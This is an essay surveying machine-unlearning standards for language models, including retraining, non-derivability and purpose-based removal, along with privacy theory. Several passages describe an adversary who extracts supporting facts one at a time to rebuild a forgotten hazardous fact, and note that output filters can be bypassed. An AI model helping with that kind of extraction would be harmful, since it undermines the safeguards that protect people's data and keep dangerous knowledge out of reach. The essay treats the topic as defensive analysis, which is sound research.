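Supporters of deep unlearning can reply that a minimal set keeps the losses small, and that a developer is free to choose the least harmful one. This reply is persuasive when one of the supporting facts has little other use. If Maria were taking nusinersen, deleting the pharmacy letter would not affect other users, while deleting the drug's approved use would harm many patients. The choice is much harder for H, because A, B and C all have legitimate uses and any cut must include at least one of them. The minimum cut method also doesn't select the least harmful set. It tends to delete facts for which the model's confidence is lower, and that confidence can be high for trivia and low for facts about a rare disease.

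### Having both facts and failing to combine them

The other main objection is that a model fails to infer much of what follows logically from what it has learned. If it can't infer the diagnosis from the letter, deleting the letter may be a needless loss.

Recent experiments show how wide this gap can be. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born, with their written reasoning turned off. It used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. Recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly combined two remembered facts 37 to 64 percent of the time, and four or more facts at most 12 percent of the time. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with decoys, the same models combined two facts correctly every time.

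Newly taught facts are even harder for models to use. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on altered facts, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan. The models could nearly always state the new fact, but when asked to name the head of state of that person's country, they often answered for the old country. They answered about 30 percent of such questions correctly, compared with just over half when using their original knowledge. Every fact in EDU-RELAT is newly taught, like the pairs that models failed to combine in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. So after superficial unlearning, the models in the EDU-RELAT experiment probably couldn't have recovered the target without writing out the steps, even though it could be derived using the rules.

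Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation. They trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts and many two-step combinations of them. The model learned to combine facts in new ways as long as the fact needed for the second step had also been used as a second step in training. If it had seen that fact only by itself, it did hardly better than chance. The researchers traced this to where the model retrieves facts. When it answers a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they haven't learned to do for facts the model has seen only by themselves.

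Two other papers found similar limits. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday. But for people held out from the combined training, models in most training set-ups nearly always failed when asked directly for the birthday of the person's friend. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely began to answer the simplest two-step questions.

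The objection doesn't answer the attack that motivated the standard. The adversary asks for the facts one by one, and can then combine them on paper or paste them back into the prompt. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested made no mistakes when two facts were in the prompt. A model that can write out its reasoning can add the facts to its own context in much the same way. Its failure to combine them without writing them out therefore gives little protection against anyone who is trying to find something out, though it does make the model less likely to reveal Maria's diagnosis to someone who wasn't looking for it.

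The gap is also likely to shrink. Zhang and colleagues changed their model so that information passed through the same layers twice. On questions whose second fact had never served as a second step in training, accuracy rose from near chance to 97 percent, or 84 percent if the first fact was also unpractised. Shi found that the fine-tuned models could still reason from the new fact but stored it in a form that the next step couldn't use. With a different training method, the models answered 62 to 71 percent of the questions correctly, more than with their original knowledge. Even changing the prompt can help. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions rose from 46 to 60 percent. Models' current failures to combine facts are therefore a poor reason to leave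 supporting facts in place.

But if failures to combine facts don't count, the standard needs some other limit on who is doing the deriving. Wu and colleagues use a fixed list of 48 rules, while Wang and colleagues limit the length of the paths and ask a language model to judge them. A more capable reasoner could find longer paths and use rules missing from the list. Someone who already knows one of the supporting facts needs even less from the model. No developer can therefore guarantee that nobody could derive the fact, and a weaker promise has to specify whom it covers, what they already know and how hard they are willing to try.

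### Whether the standard suits every request

The developer could settle these details by asking what the request is for, but the papers on deep unlearning say little about this. Wu and colleagues mention the GDPR and copyright as reasons for unlearning and then study invented families. Wang and colleagues mention copyrighted and private material and then delete relationships between characters in a novel, without asking whether a publisher has any claim over such facts. Dahal and colleagues list safety, privacy and intellectual property in one sentence and apply the same test to all three. They all assume, without arguing for it, that the reason for the request makes it necessary to remove inferences as well.

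Qian and colleagues are more careful, saying that their results concern explicit facts and don't cover private records, copyrighted passages or harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues treat personal data as a special case because they consider it isolated from other knowledge. That is plausible for a phone number, but it isn't true of a diagnosis that someone can infer from a prescription, or of the family relationships that Wu and colleagues studied.

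The adversary's attack justifies the non-derivability standard only if the request is meant to keep the fact itself from people who are looking for it. Maria may want that, because an employer who works out her diagnosis from a pharmacy letter learns the same diagnosis as one who reads her hospital notes. If she objects instead to the developer using those notes without authorisation, the retraining standard is enough, even though her diagnosis can still be derived from the letter.

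## The view that the standard should depend on the purpose of the request

Under the purpose-based standard, a developer would ask Maria why she wants her diagnosis forgotten before deciding which facts that can be inferred from it must also be removed. Two groups of researchers make most of the case for this standard, though neither states it as a single rule. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that engineers use the word "unlearning" for two different technical problems. Bogen and colleagues, who include lawyers as well as computer scientists, argue that privacy, copyright and safety rules ask for different things. Triantafillou is an author of both papers, so the groups aren't independent.

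### Untraining and unlearning

Training reduces a model's errors on a fixed set of examples. Learning, in the statistical sense, means doing better on new examples of the same kind, so a model that only memorises its examples has not learned. Triantafillou and colleagues think forgetting divides in the same way. Untraining undoes the effect of training on particular examples. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, including instances that nobody listed.

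Untraining is the retraining standard under another name. The definition of unlearning adds a larger set, F_full, which contains every example in the training data that captures the behaviour. The forget set F only has to be a representative part of it. With D as the full training data, the targets are then:

- untraining F: match a model trained on D − F
- unlearning the behaviour: match a model trained on D − F_full

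If F already contains every example of the behaviour, these are the same.

The researchers illustrate this with a training set of simple shapes, which the model initially classifies correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets both circles right, because it can learn about circles from the many others in the data. It gets the star wrong, because the data contain fewer other stars. After unlearning the behaviour "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still gets the other shapes right. The illustration assumes that a model that has never seen a circle cannot classify one.

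The star and the circles differ in how far the model memorised them. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model trained on it gets it right, minus the same probability for a model not trained on it. Suppose these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15 for the star, which gives a score of 0.80, and 0.99 and 0.98 for a circle, which gives 0.01. When a forget set contains only examples like that circle, a developer can untrain them by leaving the model as it is. The developer would have to change the model a great deal to unlearn circles from the same examples.

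Methods designed for one task can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. In other experiments, gradient ascent and NPO stopped a model from producing a target sentence, but the model then gave the same information in other words. A publisher who wanted its sentence removed could accept that result, but a government that wanted H removed could not.

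The right test also depends on the task. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data, so it is a sensible check on untraining. But a model could pass this test for every document in the forget set and still explain H if it learned H from other documents.

### Where privacy, copyright and hazards fall

Triantafillou and colleagues count users' requests to delete their own data as untraining. They count the removal of dangerous knowledge as unlearning, because nobody can list every document a model could learn it from. Copyright requests can be either, since removing specified text, such as sentences from the Harry Potter books, is untraining, while removing an artist's style based on some sample pictures is unlearning.

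This division reflects what engineers have tried to remove, and the researchers leave the legal questions to others. Even a request about a single passage can fall on either side. If a publisher objects to the use of its file, untraining that file is enough. If it wants the model to stop reproducing the passage, the developer also has to find the quotations and near-copies, which amounts to treating "this wording" as the concept and searching for its F_full. In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiments, the exact-match filter roughly achieved the removal of a single file, and the strictest filter came closer to removing the wording everywhere.

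Placing privacy under untraining is also open to dispute. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) objects that a definition of privacy has to constrain what a model's outputs reveal, whereas retraining constrains what the outputs are. Untraining Maria's hospital notes undoes their influence on the model but does nothing about the pharmacy letter.

Unlearning covers more documents, but it doesn't forbid inference either. F_full contains the examples of H, and a textbook page that states fact A is not one of them, so it stays in the data. If a model trained on such pages can work out H, the unlearned model may do so too. To block this, a developer would have to count A, B and C as examples of the dangerous behaviour, and the model would then lose ordinary chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition works only when removing a well-defined part of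 the data gives a meaningful model to compare with. They exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, that may come from many different examples. The ability to infer H from textbooks looks more like edge detection than like recognising circles.

The examples also don't determine the concept. Two circles and a star could represent "circles and stars" or "shapes without right angles", and in the second case the triangles would have to be removed too. Someone has to specify the concept, and the reason for the request is the obvious guide.

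### Judging each law on its own terms

Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds. They argue that general claims about what unlearning can do for policy are likely to be wrong, because "each legal and policy regime has its own unique features". They say researchers should instead find out in detail what a specific regime forbids and what counts as compliance, then test a specific technique against it.

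Those details determine whether removal or suppression is the right aim. If a statute requires a company to take certain records out of its training data, a filter doesn't comply, however well it works. If a rule concerns what users can see, a filter might be enough, while retraining without the records may not be, because the new model may still generate the material. A law that has both aims therefore needs both measures. Neither measure controls what people do with an output, so whether a request meant to prevent harm succeeds depends partly on things outside the model, such as what a user who asks about C already knows.

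Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators should ask for reasonable best efforts. A company that had removed the specified data and suppressed related outputs might then avoid a massive fine even if its model still produced something similar. Their impression is that most interested parties care most about suppression, but they offer no survey of the people who make requests.

*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) takes this approach to a single law, the European Union's AI Act. It lists the places where unlearning might help a company comply with the Act and notes the legal ambiguities and technical gaps in each.

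Requesters also differ in what they can ask for. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) points out that someone who supplied data can ask for specific examples to be removed. Regulators often have no access to the training data, so they must describe the knowledge they want removed. If a rule accepted only lists of files, many regulators could not make requests.

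*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting between academic researchers and data-protection regulators from around the world, held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. It reports the researchers' views and attributes none to the regulators. The researchers said that a test of forgetting should fit its goal. If the goal is to stop a model reproducing copyrighted text, the developer should test for exact reproduction and not for summaries. If the goal is to protect someone's privacy, the developer should check that the model no longer gives the facts, even in answers that don't directly summarise an existing source. A model that deduced Maria's diagnosis would fail that privacy test, although untraining would allow the deduction. So people who agree that purpose matters can still disagree about what privacy requires.

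The researchers also reported that developers were not yet routinely retraining models or changing their parameters to make them forget. Most relied on filters. At least one researcher objected that users can get around filters, and that people should care about what a model stores regardless of what it normally outputs. The meeting adds little independent support for Bogen and colleagues' argument, because two of the four researchers who attended, Cooper and Liu, had co-written the paper with Bogen.

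Yoon and colleagues agree that removing material for policy reasons is worthwhile, but object that it depends on subjective choices about what a model should produce. Deciding what to include in a forget set also involves choices, and the purpose-based standard at least requires a reason for them.

### Three modes of forgetting

A law may give people less than they can fairly demand. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, approach the question through ethics and distinguish three modes of forgetting:

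- never knowing something, or forgetting it so exactly that the model might as well never have known it, which in practice means retraining
- knowing something and forgetting it imperfectly, which is what methods that approximate retraining achieve
- knowing something and not acting on it, which is suppression

Some people can reasonably insist that a model never be trained on their work. Artists complained that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, had learned their styles from their work without their consent, and they asked the company to remove that work from the training data. For version 2.0, the company removed explicit images from the data and retrained, but its founder confirmed that it had kept the artists' work. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the company could have met the artists' demand and chose not to. It later let artists opt out of version 3.0, which put the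 burden on them to come forward. Retraining couldn't undo everything, because copies of the older model still circulate.

Imperfect forgetting might satisfy someone who mainly wants a falsehood to stop spreading. Aslam and colleagues imagine Dorian, a man with an unusual name whom anonymous posts falsely accused of fraud. The posts have disappeared from the web, but a model trained on them repeats the accusation even when asked about something else. Dorian wants the model to stop linking him to fraud, and would presumably be happy for it to keep describing him as an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. An approximate method aims to do this. But if traces remain and a clever prompt can bring the accusation back, he hasn't got what he asked for.

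Suppression satisfies people who object only to what a model outputs. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, sometimes reproduced public code almost word for word, which raised questions about licences and credit. GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches and did not retrain the model. The filter may satisfy a programmer who objected to the copying, but it does nothing for one who objected to the training. Aslam and colleagues compare the second programmer to a citizen whose government has recorded everywhere she goes. She objects to the government having the records at all, so even a perfect guarantee that no one will ever use them doesn't answer her complaint.

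Aslam and colleagues also explain why people can demand more of a model than of a person. Nobody can fairly require a friend to forget an embarrassing evening completely, because people can't forget at will. A developer can retrain a model, at least in principle, so people can fairly ask for that. This argument shows that developers can meet the demand, but not that one person's request justifies the cost of retraining a large model, and they leave room for developers to argue that it doesn't.

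Inference causes trouble for their strongest mode. They say that a system knows something if it has encoded the information in a way that lets it reproduce or act on it. A model retrained without Maria's hospital notes hasn't trained on her diagnosis, but if it can reliably work out the diagnosis from the pharmacy letter, it arguably knows the diagnosis by their definition. Retraining without a piece of information is therefore the same as never knowing it, except when the model can infer it.

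### One document, three requests

One objection is that the same document can prompt requests with different purposes. Suppose Lena, a chemist, publishes a memoir with a chapter about how she developed method H and how an accident during the work damaged her lungs. The chapter contains personal data about her health, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. Lena later regrets the disclosure and asks a developer to make its model forget her lung condition. Her publisher asks for the model to forget the text, and a government asks for it to forget H.

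The developer can start by deleting every copy of the chapter, and under the retraining standard it could stop there if the chapter were the whole forget set. Under a purpose-based standard, what else it has to address depends on the request. For Lena, it might have to deal with a local news report that she now carries an oxygen cylinder, since readers could infer lung disease from it. For the publisher, it would look for long quotations in reviews but could leave the summaries alone. For the government, it would look for other accounts of H, including lecture notes that share no wording with the chapter, and would have to decide what to do about A, B and C.

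The objection is less serious than it looks, because the duties depend on what a document contains and a developer can apply them all at once. This doesn't work when someone has a reason to keep what another person wants removed. For example, a colleague injured in the same accident might want the model to keep describing the accident, and the developer's safety team might need the chapter to train a filter that recognises H.

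*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a request specify what to remove, who authorised the removal and how far it extends. For example, a person who asks a developer to remove her address hasn't authorised it to remove everything about the same location. The paper calls for explicit approval and appeal procedures where permissions conflict or the developer has a duty to keep something. The developer can learn what each person wants from the purpose of their request, but none of the three standards can determine whose claim should take priority.

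### When one person's deletion exposes another

Conflicts can arise even when every request is about privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case involving a median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand pounds, and a company publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, asks the company to delete her record, and it recalculates the median exactly as if she had never taken part. Four salaries remain. If the company takes the lower of the middle two as the median, the new figure is 30, which exposes the salary of someone who made no request.

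One could object that an exact median is a bad statistic to publish if salaries are secret. The researchers therefore constructed a task that a company can perform once with strong privacy protection, but that exposes nearly everyone if the company honours deletions by perfect retraining. A simpler version of the attack starts with a secret list of some of the *n* people in a town. A published statistic counts the people whose number of records leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has contributed 3*n* records for every person, and each person on the secret list has one additional record. At first the remainders are all 0 or 1, so the count is zero.

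The attacker picks a group of people and deletes two of the contributed records for each of them. Those on the secret list now have a remainder of 2 and the others a remainder of 1, so the new count is the number of group members on the list. Deleting one more record for each member restores the original remainders, and the attacker can ask about another group. Adding a little random noise to each count doesn't help for long, because answers about enough groups still reveal most of the list. This version requires the attacker to control a huge number of records, but the full construction requires very few.

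The attack depends on seeing a new result after each deletion, so a developer who handles many requests in a single retraining gives an attacker less to compare. The attack is still a strong argument against treating retraining as enough to protect privacy. Cohen and colleagues propose instead that someone who sees the original model and then makes deletion requests should learn nothing more about the remaining people than the original model and the deleted records already reveal. This rule protects the people who remain in the data, but a developer would need a separate rule to protect the person who asked for deletion.

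### Filters that keep what they hide

Secrecy and deletion can also conflict. A filter that stops a system from saying that Maria has diabetes may have to store her name next to the diagnosis, even if she wants that information deleted. Anyone who obtained the filter's list would then learn what she wanted hidden. Bogen and colleagues mention an older example from Facebook, which asked people to upload intimate images that others might share without their consent, so that it could recognise and remove copies.

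The difficulty is smaller if the filter applies a general rule. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, requires robust output filters or other measures on outputs where retraining would be disproportionate. It prefers rules that prevent a system from generating any personal data over blacklists of people who have exercised their rights. For example, a rule against naming any private individual's illness would protect Maria without mentioning her. It would also block some harmless requests, such as a patient's request for help summarising her own notes.

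The CNIL also doesn't treat possible future requests as a reason to keep everything. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, it explains that an organisation that should blur the faces in a set of photographs need not keep them visible just so people can exercise their rights later.

General rules work less well for the novel, because a filter can't recognise its wording without something to compare outputs with. A publisher worried about lost sales may not mind a copy kept inside a filter, but an author who objects to the company holding the book at all would. With H, the filter has to recognise dangerous instructions, and the developer can keep the filter on its own servers, away from users. But if the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

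### Who chooses the purpose

The objection that worries me most is that a developer could choose whichever purpose carries the lightest duty. Even if Maria had objected to the use of her notes, the developer could record her request as a complaint about exposure, add a filter and declare the matter closed. Developers have an incentive to do this because suppression is the weakest, easiest and cheapest option, according to Aslam and colleagues. Gray and Smith's summary suggests that it is also the usual one.

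Aslam and colleagues want developers to state publicly which mode of forgetting they aim for and to justify any choice weaker than never knowing. They also want regulators to specify the required mode in advance, based on the sensitivity of the data, the potential harm and the rights at stake. A regulator might demand something close to retraining for sensitive personal data and accept suppression for some public information. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that developers should consider where a request came from and whether it is legitimate, and keep records that others can audit.

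Disclosure alone would do little for Maria, who can't dispute a developer's account of its costs. The reply is convincing only if she or a regulator states the purpose and the developer has to accept it. Xu and colleagues distinguish the party that submits a request, the party that approves it and the operator that carries it out, but they allow one party to hold several roles. A developer that both approves and carries out requests can easily reinterpret them.

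A developer can abuse the retraining standard in the same way by drawing up a short forget set, and the non-derivability standard by assuming an adversary who knows little and gives up easily. The purpose-based standard is no worse in this respect, and a stated purpose is easier for an outsider to understand than a list of a million files.

Requesters can exaggerate too. A politician might describe an accurate report of corruption as a privacy matter, and a company might call criticism of its product hazardous. Aslam and colleagues worry that powerful people could use unlearning to shape what the public remembers, and requiring that nobody be able to infer a fact would let them remove the surrounding evidence as well. Whoever approves requests therefore has to be able to reject a stated purpose, and "privacy" is too vague a label for that. It covers both Maria's objection to the use of her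 notes and her objection to anyone guessing her illness, which have very different consequences for the pharmacy letter.

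## Whether an inference drawn from other people's data violates a person's privacy

Suppose a developer removes Maria's hospital notes and the pharmacy letter from the training data, then retrains the model. A user types in Maria's age, her postcode and the symptoms she has mentioned online, and the model answers that she probably has diabetes. It learned to connect these details with diabetes from data on thousands of other patients. If this answer violates Maria's privacy, removing her own documents could never be enough to protect it; otherwise, retraining has already given her everything she could ask for on privacy grounds.

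### The smoker's cancer risk

The best-known argument that such answers are harmless to privacy comes from a dispute over the US census. In 2021 the Census Bureau was preparing to publish its 2020 results under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published figures. In a working paper, Kenny and co-workers used trial data from the new system to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions seemed as accurate as those from the 2010 census, and the researchers concluded that the system might not protect everybody's privacy.

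Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography disagreed in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They give the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can conclude that his risk is high. But scientists discovered the link before he was born, so the discovery can't have violated his privacy. Saying that it did would mean treating science itself as an attack on privacy. By the same reasoning, Kenny's team learned from the census how names and neighbourhoods relate to ethnicity, which is what a census is for, and the census disclosed nobody's answers.

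Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* that an unwanted inference breaches someone's privacy only if including that person's own record caused it. Their example is a large American study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972. An insurer may charge a smoker born in 1990 more because of the study's findings, and she may well resent that, but the study contained no information about her to disclose.

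To judge whether an organisation's published result violates a woman's privacy, Kifer and colleagues compare it with the result that would have appeared if the organisation had first replaced her record with somebody else's. If they instead compared what people believe about her before and after publication, every discovery about people like her would count as a violation of her privacy. If a count of 52-year-old women is 523 with her record and 522 without it, only that difference of one could expose her, and differential privacy hides it by adding a little random noise.

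Bun and colleagues add that a prediction of this kind is not really about the individual, because it changes if she moves across the country or changes her name. This is the weakest part of their case. A deduction from Maria's pharmacy letter would also change if the letter named a different drug, yet the letter plainly discloses something about her. The two cases differ in whose records the conclusion came from. The smoking argument therefore justifies keeping the other patients' records, at least as far as Maria's privacy is concerned, but not the pharmacy letter, which is a record about her. It also shows that people who discover a pattern do not violate her privacy by doing so, but it does not settle whether someone else may apply the pattern to her.

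### Why useful data always teach something about someone

Privacy researchers once hoped to meet a stronger standard, which the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977. Under it, access to a statistical database should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without that access. The non-derivability standard requires something similar of a model, but only for the facts that people ask to have forgotten.

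Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's demand. In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This alone reveals little, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as, say, 66 inches, that person can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. The published average would expose her height even if she had refused to take part or had her record deleted.

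The general proof shows that something similar can happen with any release that teaches people something they couldn't have predicted. In a simplified version, a secret about someone is the number 58, and a forthcoming report will contain the unpredictable digits 31. A person who knows both writes a note by adding the digits in pairs and dropping any tens. Since 5 and 3 make 8, and 8 and 1 make 9, the note contains 89, which by itself could stand for any two-digit secret. Once the report appears, anyone holding the note can subtract 31, the information that makes the report useful, and recover 58. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, show that this still works if the publisher blurs the figures, as long as they stay accurate enough to be useful.

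Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. Public statistics have no such key, and anyone who learns from them may also misuse them. Dwork therefore replaced Dalenius's absolute promise with a relative one. Under differential privacy, a harmful disclosure may still happen to someone, but its probability must be almost the same whether or not she contributes her data.

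Dwork and Naor acknowledge that the adversary in their proof is arguably contrived, because people rarely receive a note designed to help them uncover a secret. The theorem rules out a privacy guarantee that holds whatever outsiders already know. It doesn't show that every inference is acceptable, or that developers can't prevent specific, foreseeable ones, such as a model naming Maria's illness when a user supplies her symptoms.

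### Deletion that leaves no trace and still allows the guess

Researchers who define deletion mathematically mostly use the same relative comparison. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gives the strictest of the well-known definitions. It compares the real world, in which a user gives an organisation data and later has it deleted, with an imaginary one in which she never contacted the organisation. The organisation's memory, together with everything outsiders have seen of it, must be the same or very nearly the same in both worlds. Even an empty space between two stored files could break this rule by revealing that a third was once there. Later papers call this deletion-as-compliance or deletion-as-confidentiality.

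The definition also restricts what the organisation does before anyone asks for deletion, because once it has shown the user's data to someone else, it can't make things as they would have been had she never appeared. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this rules out a public bulletin board, where people post messages for others to read. They propose deletion-as-control, under which an organisation may use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, its internal state must not depend on her data, except through effects the data have already had on other people. For example, if Bob copied Alice's message into his own post, Alice's deletion doesn't remove Bob's copy.

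To check this, one asks whether the organisation could have reached its present state without Alice. Let R be the random numbers that its software used, and let q be all the messages it received from everyone else. The organisation complies if there is a way to choose replacement random numbers R′ such that

- R′ is distributed like R, within the same kind of ε and δ limits as the retraining standard uses
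- running the software again on q alone, with R′, leads to the same state with probability at least 1 − δ.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a program starts from a secret random digit, adds the digits people send it, and keeps only the last digit of the total. It starts at 3, Alice sends 4, and the others send a total of 6, so it ends at 3. Without Alice, the program would have ended at 3 if it had started at 7, which was just as likely as starting at 3. The result therefore gives no information about what she sent, and the program can comply with her request by doing nothing.

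The same reasoning applies to a model. Cohen, Smith and colleagues show that if a developer trains it with differential privacy and then deletes the training data, the developer can ignore every later deletion request and still comply. No individual had much effect on the model, so there is hardly anything to undo. Suppose all the patients whose records were used to train a model to recognise diabetes asked for deletion. The retraining standard would require removing whatever the model had learned from them, but under deletion-as-control it could keep its full accuracy. The researchers also prove that such a model satisfies an approximate form of the stricter leave-no-trace definition. A developer can therefore make it almost impossible to tell that Maria's record ever existed, while still using the model to infer her illness from what it learned from other people's records.

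Cohen, Smith and colleagues don't present deletion-as-control as the whole of privacy, and say that people who need greater protection should not rely on it alone. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, go further, arguing that deletion compliance is separate from privacy. Their definition lets an organisation keep only information that could be reconstructed from what other people have already seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues reply that, in some versions of the bulletin board, this would let the organisation keep any message that somebody had read.

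### Other people have privacy too

An output that can be reproduced from everyone else's data may still expose those other people. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, whose median example showed how one person's deletion can expose another's salary, describes a definition by Chourasia and Shah that requires that, after someone's deletion, it be possible to imitate the organisation's output using all the data except hers. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues point out that the imitator receives every remaining record in full, so the definition isn't designed to protect those who remain.

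They also show that it can fail to protect the person who asks for deletion. Suppose a service holds Alice's secret digit, 5, and publishes a random digit, 7. When she asks for deletion, the service adds her digit to the published one, drops the ten from the total of 12, and publishes 2. Each published digit is random when taken alone, and anyone could imitate it without knowing anything about Alice. But a reader who saw both can subtract 7 from 2, add the ten back and get 5. A test applied to only one output at a time will not detect this.

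Their own definition, which protects people whose records remain, requires that someone with only the first output and the deleted records could imitate every later output. For example, an organisation can publish a total with random noise added, then subtract each deleted value exactly. Anyone who knew the deleted values could do the same subtraction, so the updates reveal nothing new about the people who remain. The definition deliberately excludes whatever the first output reveals. If someone could already use the original model to guess Maria's illness from other patients' records, the definition allows this to continue.

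The timing of deletion requests can also leave people exposed. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) imagine that Bob tests a model before the developer publishes its parameters. It doesn't repeat his personal information, so he doesn't request deletion. The developer then processes other people's deletions, and the published model does repeat his information, when it is too late for him to withdraw his data. Because his data were in the training set all along, this would be a possible breach even under the smoking argument, but the example shows that people can tell little in advance about what others' choices will expose.

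### Twins, relatives and genomes

The smoking argument is most persuasive when the other people are strangers. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, examine what happens when they aren't. They measure inferential privacy by how far a published result can shift an observer's belief about a person. In terms of odds, the limit is

odds after seeing the result ≤ e^ν × odds before

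where a smaller ν (nu) means better protection. When people's records are independent of each other, ν is the same as ε, the limit that differential privacy sets. When records are correlated, it can be much larger.

Their first example is a woman called Athena, whose identical twin Adina always has the same entry in the database. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record to ε, but if Athena's record were different, Adina's would be too, so the limit for both changes together is 2ε. With *n* identical records, it would be *n*ε. Suppose ε is 0.5 and an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Athena has some illness. A result from a database of unrelated people could raise this to at most 15 percent. With a twin the maximum is 23 percent, and with ten identical records it is 94 percent, even though the privacy guarantee still holds for each record.

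Real correlations are weaker, and Ghosh and Kleinberg show when they are weak enough to ignore. They add up how strongly everybody else's data influence the odds for one person. If this total is at most *r* < 1 for every person, ν can't exceed 2ε/(1 − *r*). A total of 0.5 gives a limit of 4ε, and 0.9 gives 20ε. Once the total passes 1, there may be no limit. In some networks of relatives or friends, a tiny increase in ε can cause a sudden jump in what an observer can infer. When the correlations are positive, as they usually are in families, even a method as common as adding noise to a simple total produces the worst case.

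In a 2017 summary of this work, Ghosh and Kleinberg accept that people don't generally regard the smoking inference as a violation, because it reflects knowledge of a population. But they say that protection from inferences based on other people's data is desirable in some cases, and Athena's is surely one of them. Under the test of Kifer and colleagues, a company that publishes Adina's genome doesn't breach Athena's privacy if Athena never supplied a sample, even though it has published what amounts to Athena's genome. "Other people's data" can mean anything from a study of a million strangers to a near-copy of the person's own data, and the smoking argument works only for data closer to the study.

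Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes a brother who lets a developer train a model on his genome and a sister who asks for hers to be deleted. Even if the developer removes her record perfectly, the model may still be able to infer her traits from family patterns it learned from his. The article raises the question of whose right should prevail and suggests that families might need to hold privacy rights collectively. It also argues that, since genomic models could save many lives, governing what they do with such data may be better than insisting on complete erasure.

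Engineers can partly address this problem for small groups. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) describes a popular approach to correlated records, which is to apply differential privacy with a stricter limit, for example by protecting a group of people as if they were one person. For Athena and Adina this means halving ε, which makes the results somewhat less accurate. But nobody can protect all diabetics this way and still learn about diabetes from their records, so the obstacle is again usefulness, as Dwork argued.

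### Whether a prediction can wrong the person it concerns

Maria has no twin in the training data. The model infers her diagnosis by combining what the user types with patterns from other patients. Bogen and colleagues liken this to "ununlearning", Shumailov and colleagues' term for forgotten knowledge that comes back through the prompt. The term doesn't quite fit, because the user and the model together have produced the diagnosis for the first time. The retrained model never had it, and the user may never have known it.

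*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021), a paper on the ethics of data analytics, explains how this can wrong her even if the smoking argument is right. Learning from a sample that certain symptoms go with diabetes is a statistical inference about a population. Applying the pattern to one woman and treating her as diabetic is a prediction, which turns "she might have it" into "she has it". Mühlhoff calls the step from inference to prediction the prediction gap. Whoever takes it is betting on an individual without full information.

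By his definition, someone violates a person's predictive privacy if they use many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom. The prediction needn't be correct. An employer who rejects Maria because a model wrongly predicts that she is ill has harmed her as much as one whose model was right. Nobody needs to learn what was predicted either, since software can raise her insurance premium without showing anyone the reason.

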